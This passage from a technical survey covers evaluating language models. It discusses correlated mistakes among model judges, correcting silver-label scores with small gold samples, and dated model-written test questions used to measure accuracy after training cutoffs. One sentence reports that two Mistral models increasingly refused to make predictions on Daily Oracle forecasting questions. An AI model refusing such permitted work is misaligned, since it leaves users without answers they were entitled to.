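Several annotators could also vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items in which they had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The gold label was the majority choice of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two models' mistakes, *k* models provide about as much information as

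*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent ones. With φ at 0.391, nine models are worth 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single model on 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of those mistakes are reasonable readings, and panels may do better on clearer material. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses model-made labels for product data, 21 combinations of model and prompt provided only about as much evidence as 2.6 independent votes, although the panel outperformed every individual judge. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes. A panel can thus produce somewhat better silver labels, but its unanimity is much weaker evidence than the number of votes suggests.

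Gorbett and colleagues also show that some shared mistakes can be detected without gold labels. They give both models pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share a mistake. But if both accept only the false claim, the method misses the mistake because their answers are as consistent as correct ones. The method therefore gives a minimum number of shared mistakes and cannot show that there are few.

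### Correcting the score with a small gold sample

The direct remedy is to label a random sample of the new text by hand and measure how far the silver score is off. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this into a general method with confidence intervals. For accuracy, the estimate is

average silver mark on the large set + average of (gold mark − silver mark) on the gold sample.

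Suppose a model agrees with the silver labels on 80% of 10,000 items. People then label another 200 items from the same text, which also have silver labels. On 180 of these, the model is either right by both labels or wrong by both. On 13, it is right by the human label but wrong by the silver label, and on 7 the reverse is true. The correction is (13 − 7) / 200 = +0.03, which raises the estimated accuracy from 0.80 to 0.83.

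The standard error combines the uncertainty of both parts. The correction is 1 or −1 on 10% of the gold items and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.10 − 0.03² = 0.0991. The variance of the silver marks is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. This gives

√(0.0991 / 200 + 0.16 / 10,000) = 0.023.

An accuracy of 0.83 estimated from the 200 gold items alone would have a standard error of √(0.83 × 0.17 / 200) = 0.027. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the gold sample, so another 100,000 silver items would hardly reduce it.

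*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor silver labels make the method's estimate less precise but do not bias it. If the labels are very poor, the basic version can be less precise than using the gold sample alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by giving the silver labels less weight when they are less informative. In the example, the best weight is about 0.62, which lowers the standard error to 0.020.

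The basic method assumes that the gold sample and the large set come from the same distribution, so a correction measured on old text can be wrong for new text. In the running example, the correction on the old text is 0.90 − 0.86 = +0.04. Applied to the new text, it raises 0.78 to 0.82, which leaves a false decline of eight points. Existing gold labels from 1989 or 1996 therefore can't replace gold labels on a sample of the new articles. The method also requires that the annotator not be trained on the gold sample, because its labels there would then be better than on the rest of the text.

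Each model needs its own correction, as Kim and colleagues also advise. In the reversal example, the model with an accuracy of 0.90 needs a correction of −0.05 and the one with 0.95 needs +0.05. Separate corrections add little work, because the same hand-labelled items can be used for every model.

For coreference, a researcher could treat each article as one item and average the differences between each article's gold and silver scores. The usual CoNLL score pools counts over all the articles, so this average would estimate a slightly different quantity.

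### How much labelling this saves

In the example, the weighted method is as precise as about 360 gold items would be on their own. The silver labels have made 200 gold labels worth 1.8 times as many. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method of this kind can do better than a factor of

1 / (1 − *r*²),

where *r* is the correlation between the gold and silver marks, however many silver labels there are. They also prove that the factor is at most 2 when the silver marks match the gold marks no more often than the tested model is right. In a two-class task, this means whenever the annotator is no more accurate than the model.

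For the model with an accuracy of 0.90 and independent mistakes, the largest possible factor is 2.5 if the annotator's accuracy is 0.95, 1.6 if it is 0.90, and 1.3 if it is 0.85. An annotator that is less accurate on newer text therefore saves the least work on that text, where gold labels are missing.

Actual savings are often smaller than the limit. In Dorner and colleagues' main tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, the best possible savings factor stayed below two except when leading models graded a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Using the annotator's probabilities instead of its final answers helped somewhat.

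The limit does not apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. That exception is of little use here, because an annotator that produces silver labels for names or coreference groups does the same task as the system under test. The savings could be larger when a strong modern annotator is used to test an old, weak tagger.

Precision matters because ageing often changes scores by only a few points. If the standard error is 0.020 in each period, the standard error of the difference between two periods is about 0.028, so an apparent drop of five points could be due to chance. Reducing the standard error in each period to 0.010 would require about 800 gold items in the example with the silver labels, or 1,400 without them. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for calculating such sample sizes before labelling starts.

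### Checks for a silver comparison

The most useful check is to score the annotator model against gold labels on random samples from both periods, with the same people labelling both samples under the same rules. A fall in the annotator's accuracy may explain part of any drop in the silver scores. Even if its accuracy has not fallen, the annotator and the systems being tested may share more or fewer mistakes than before, so researchers should also compare each system's gold and silver scores on these samples.

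The sample has to include items on which the system and the annotator agree, because both may be wrong on some of them. In a two-class task, labeling only the disagreements is enough to tell which of the two is more accurate, but not whether both have become worse.

Where old gold labels exist, researchers can check whether silver labels rank the systems in the same order as the gold labels do. The two rankings matched for the four systems on the 1989 Journal articles. This makes it less likely that silver labels fail badly on similar text, but it is little evidence of how well they work on articles from 2023.

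Scoring systems against a second annotator, trained on different labels, is a further test that takes little extra work. If a system's drop disappears with the second annotator, the first annotator's labels are a likely cause. A drop that remains may still come from mistakes that both annotators make. An accurate annotator is usually a better choice than one picked only because it comes from another model family.

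*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that researchers state whether a score is raw or corrected, describe the gold sample, and explain which sources of random variation the confidence interval covers. It also warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can rank the worse one higher.

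## Test questions that language models write from dated documents

In a newer practice, a language model reads a dated document and writes both a question about it and the answer, which lets researchers build a new test every day. On some of these tests, models do much worse on questions about the time after their training cutoff, the date at which their training data ends, but on others they show no decline. This difference probably has less to do with who wrote the questions than with whether the answers depend on recent events.

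### How a model writes a test

In *StreamingQA*, an early example, Liška, Kočiský and colleagues (2022) gave a language model a news article and an answer taken from it (a name, date or phrase), and the model wrote the question. Three people had to approve each question.

Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, automated the process in a test called Daily Oracle. Every day, their program picks six articles from American outlets such as CNN and NPR, and language models do the rest:

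1. A model summarises what is new in the article.
2. A model writes two true/false questions, one for each answer, and two multiple-choice questions.
3. The same model adds three wrong options to each multiple-choice question.
4. A model gives each question 0 to 2 points on seven criteria, such as whether the answer is correct and whether it was unknowable before the article appeared. Questions with at least 13 of the 14 points stay in.

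One question is about the state where officials would report the second known human case of bird flu in the US, and the answer is Texas. The tests below use 31,510 questions from January 2020 to December 2024.

As with silver labels, one model's mistakes can end up in the test of another. But unlike a silver annotator, the model that writes the questions usually has an easier task than the system being tested, because only the question writer is given the article. It can therefore write a correct question about an event missing from its training data, so agreement with an imperfect annotator is less of a problem. The question writer influences the test through its choice of facts, wording and wrong options.

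An answer taken from a correct theorem can be wrong if the question is poorly worded. *RealMath* (Zhang, Petrui and colleagues, 2025) turns theorems from research papers into questions. One example uses a theorem about permutations, which are orderings of the numbers 1 to *n*. For even *n*, the theorem gives the number of "shallow, 123-avoiding centrosymmetric permutations" as *n*²/4 + 1. The question made from it leaves out the word *shallow*. For *n* = 4, the theorem gives 5, but six permutations fit the question as worded. The tested models also get the paper's text up to the theorem, which may make the meaning clear. The researchers reviewed 633 questions by hand and found that about 6% fell short of their standards.

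Automatic checks catch only some of the problems with model-written questions. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026), a test of web search, uses GPT-5.1 to write questions that draw on several news articles. It keeps a question only if GPT-5.1 reaches the same answer when it works through the articles again. A human reviewer still rejected about 15% of the questions that passed. GPT-5.1 checks its own work because weaker models would have rejected too many hard questions, but a question also passes if GPT-5.1 misreads the articles the same way both times.

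### Theorems from before and after the cutoff

Researchers often treat a drop in scores after a model's training cutoff as a sign of contamination, meaning that the model saw the older test items in training. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) examined how reliable that sign is. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted on arXiv from May 2023 to June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from 1,098 of these papers into questions that have one definite answer and take more than five steps of reasoning. A manual check removed 47 questions, leaving 1,643.

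The table gives the change in accuracy from the months before each model's cutoff to the months after it, in percentage points.

| Model | Training cutoff | Physics | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | October 2023 | +1.6 | +2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | July 2024 | +4.4 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | August 2024 | +5.1 | +1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | +5.9 | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | +0.4 | −5.2 |
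| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | +2.5 | +4.1 |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | +4.9 | −3.5 |
| o4-mini | June 2024 | +3.7 | +1.6 |

The average change is a gain of 2.19 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.61 to 3.78. That interval is too narrow because it treats the sixteen changes as independent, although all eight models answered the same questions. If the physics questions from 2025 happened to be easy, all eight physics scores would rise together. The average gain is 3.6 points in physics and 0.8 in mathematics. The data rule out a large general decline but are weak evidence of a real improvement.

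### The same papers with words left out

Zhang, Dev and colleagues got a different result when they used the papers' own wording. They removed five important terms from each of 400 abstracts and asked three of the models to fill the gaps. Accuracy was lower after the cutoff by 0.7 points for o4-mini, 1.5 for Llama 4 Scout and 2.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On abstracts from the RealMath papers, accuracy fell further for three older models, by 3.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.8 for GPT-4o-mini and 5.3 for Llama 3.1 405B.

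Each of the first three drops is small enough to be chance. With 2,000 blanks split about evenly around the cutoff, chance could produce a difference of up to about four points, even if every blank counts as a separate observation. The fact that all six models did worse after the cutoff is stronger evidence, though they were all tested on the same two sets of abstracts.

The paper presents this as a contrast between questions that a model wrote and questions taken directly from the source, but o4-mini also chose which terms to blank out. The two tests differ in whether they keep the original wording and in whether the task is to supply a missing term or work out a result. The experiment cannot show which of these differences matters.

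Two further experiments change the wording of the problems but keep the task the same. In the first, o4-mini rewrote 400 LiveCodeBench programming problems with new names, settings and values, keeping them solvable by the same method. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on original problems from after their training cutoffs than on earlier ones, but they showed no clear decline on the rewritten problems.

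The second experiment used multiple-choice questions about dated events from Wikipedia, and o4-mini rephrased the questions but not the answer options. With rephrasing, the change after the cutoff went from −7.6 to −5.0 points for GPT-4o-mini, from −2.7 to −0.6 for GPT-3.5 and from −1.0 to +2.8 for GPT-4. Rephrasing made the decline smaller but did not always remove it.

### Why the theorem questions show no decline

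Zhang, Dev and colleagues suggest that a rewritten question resembles its source too little for a model to recall the source. To test this, they took 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, and made one fill-in-the-blank question and one rewritten question from each. They estimated how strongly each of 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, had influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked as the strongest influence for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions and 17.5% of the rewritten ones.

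This fits their explanation, but a fill-in-the-blank question nearly copies part of the paper, so a high ranking is to be expected. The ranking also does not show that seeing the paper made the model's answer more accurate.

Other explanations are possible. A strong model can derive a theorem's result without having seen the paper, and a single paper may leave too little trace in training to help much. In either case, the model would have no advantage on papers from before its cutoff. Later questions may also be easier. Zhang, Dev and colleagues mention that the growing number of papers may include more trivial ones, which would hide a decline. A model trained before May 2023 could have served as a control, since any rise in its score would have to come from the questions.

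The cutoffs are also uncertain. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that one model can have several partial cutoffs and that the declared date can be wrong by months or years. Such an error puts some papers on the wrong side of the cutoff and makes any drop look smaller. But it would affect both kinds of question, so it doesn't explain why their results differed.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues do not conclude from the lack of a decline that a model was not trained on the source. The 40 papers were certainly in OLMo 2's training data, yet most of the rewritten questions could not be traced back to them.

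### News questions with falling scores

In Daily Oracle, the average accuracy of eight models fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true/false questions between the start of 2020 and the end of 2024, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple choice. Part of the true/false drop comes from two Mistral models that increasingly refused to make predictions, since refusals count as wrong. Without those models, the drop between the yearly averages for 2020 and 2024 is 9.5 points instead of 11.9.

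The questions could also have become harder, and Dai and colleagues do not correct for this. But their published scores allow a rough check. GPT-3.5's training data ends before 2022, so it had no knowledge of events in either 2022 or 2024, and most of the change in its score between those years should come from the questions.

| Model | Training cutoff | True/false, 2022 | True/false, 2024 | Multiple choice, 2022 | Multiple choice, 2024 |
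|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 44.4 | 43.1 |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 60.4 | 56.9 | 66.8 | 51.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 78.1 | 64.3 | 74.3 | 61.8 |

On multiple-choice questions, GPT-3.5 lost 1.3 points and GPT-4 lost 15.1, so harder questions are unlikely to explain most of GPT-4's drop. The obvious alternative is missing knowledge. On true/false questions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost almost the same amount (3.3 and 3.5 points), so GPT-4's drop there doesn't suggest that it lacked knowledge. Claude lost 12 to 14 points on both question types. GPT-3.5 is an imperfect control because harder questions have less effect on the score of a model that often guesses.

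The decline also begins well before the cutoff. Claude's true/false score fell from 81.2 on questions from 2020 to 74.4 on questions from 2023, although its training data covers those years. Five of the models have known cutoffs, and each was tested on two question types. In only six of these ten comparisons was the yearly decline steeper after the cutoff. Dai and colleagues suggest that scores fall early because recent events are underrepresented in training data. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) offers a similar explanation for medical guidelines, where accuracy falls roughly linearly as the guidelines get newer, with no sharp drop at the cutoff.

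Dai and colleagues used GPT-4 to write questions from articles up to September 2024 and then switched to GPT-4o, so the questions from the last few months are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. A daily test has to change models eventually, and rewriting some old questions with the new model would show how much difference the change makes.

### FreshBench and questions written by people

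Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, found even larger drops with a test called FreshBench. Its questions come from Good Judgment Open, a website where people forecast events, so no model wrote them. One question is about President Biden's approval rating on a certain day, and the options are ranges of percentages. FreshBench has 2,769 questions, according to Dai and colleagues.

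The November 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 66% of questions from before its release and 36% to 47% of those from the two-month periods after it. GPT-4o fell from 62% to 39%. The smaller Llama 2 7B started lower, with 27% before its release and between 18% and 33% afterwards.

Zhu and colleagues use the release date as the cutoff, although training data ends earlier, so some of the "before" questions are about events that happened after the training data ended. This probably makes the drop look smaller than it is. The questions also vary in difficulty. GPT-3.5 scored 29% on questions from May and June 2023 and 45% on questions from September and October, though both periods are after its release.

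On questions from July and August 2024, the GPT-4 versions from June and November 2023 scored 36% and 43%, and the newer GPT-4o scored 39%. A year's difference in age mattered little when the events were unknown to all three models. This suggests that the models lost the benefit of knowing the outcomes, rather than gradually getting worse at predicting them.

### Which differences in design matter

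A model also wrote the questions in Daily Oracle, where accuracy does decline, so model-written questions can't explain the lack of a decline in *Test of Time*. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence, using 9,000 multiple-choice questions on financial facts that became public between January 2023 and September 2026. Computer programs wrote 65% of the questions from economic and market data, and GPT wrote the rest from analysts' reports. Between the first and last four months of a 13-month window, accuracy fell by 50.2 points for GPT-6 Astra and 10.1 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers analyzed the two kinds of question separately for three models, including Astra, and found declines on both.

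Four older models, trained before any of those months, lost an average of 3.9 points on the same questions. They scored close to the 25% that guessing would give, so harder questions could hardly have lowered their scores much. But their scores still show that the newer questions didn't simply contain fewer clues to the right option.

The most likely explanation for the opposite results is that the questions differ in what a model needs to answer them. A capable model can sometimes derive the result of a new theorem, but nobody can work out from general principles which state had the second bird flu case. Zhu and colleagues found a similar contrast when they measured how well models predict text. Predictions got worse on newer BBC articles but stayed steady on new Wikipedia text. When they had GPT-4o classify samples, it judged 92% of the BBC text to be about recent events and 98% of the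 Wikipedia text to be about historical ones, which suggests that a document's date is a poor guide to whether a reader needs recent knowledge to understand it.

The length of the study may matter too, since a slow decline would be easier to see in Daily Oracle, which covers five years, than in *Test of Time*, which covers just over two. Later theorems could also be easier than earlier ones, while later news questions could be harder.

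### Three causes of a decline after the cutoff

A model may do worse on questions from after its cutoff because it doesn't know about recent events, because it had memorised the older test items, or because it understands newer text less well. Each of these possible causes requires a different test.

Missing knowledge is clearest when the answer depends on something that changed after the cutoff. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) had a model write questions about amended German laws. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. Email objections have been valid since 1 January 2025, but the earlier law required a signed written objection. A model trained only on the old law will get this wrong, however good its reading comprehension. The models' answers to such questions were much worse without help, and improved substantially when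 the researchers supplied the version of the law in force on the relevant date.

Researchers can detect memorised test items by comparing a model's scores on the original wording and a rewritten version, as Zhang, Dev and colleagues did. In their Wikipedia test, rephrasing removed 2.6 points of GPT-4o-mini's decline, which may have come from familiarity with the text. The other 5.0 points need another explanation, such as missing knowledge. This division is rough because rewriting can also change a question's difficulty. Daily Oracle's decline is unlikely to come from memorised items, because its questions were newly written. A model may have been trained on the article behind a question, but that counts as knowledge of the event.

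To detect weaker language understanding, a test must give the model the text it needs, as name tagging and coreference tests do. Dai and colleagues ran such a test by giving models the article behind each question. Accuracy rose to around 90%, but most models still did somewhat worse on newer articles. Dai and colleagues attribute this to outdated internal representations of language. They did not compare older and newer models to rule out another possible cause, that the questions about newer articles were harder.

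*FinCutBench* tested four models on recalling companies' earnings per share from memory and, separately, on forecasting them from supplied financial reports, with an older model as a control. GPT-5.6 Sol's recall was 87% for results published before its knowledge cutoff and 31% for later ones. Forecasting errors roughly doubled for all four models in the later quarters, but they rose at least as much for the control, so those quarters were probably harder to predict. The comparison therefore found no measurable loss in Sol's ability to use the documents it was given.

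*LongSocialBench* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Its questions concern online discussions that the models can read in full, and the models did not do systematically better on threads from 2008 to 2018 than on threads from early 2026. However, the old threads come from Stack Exchange and the new ones from Hacker News, so a difference between the two sites could hide a small effect of age.
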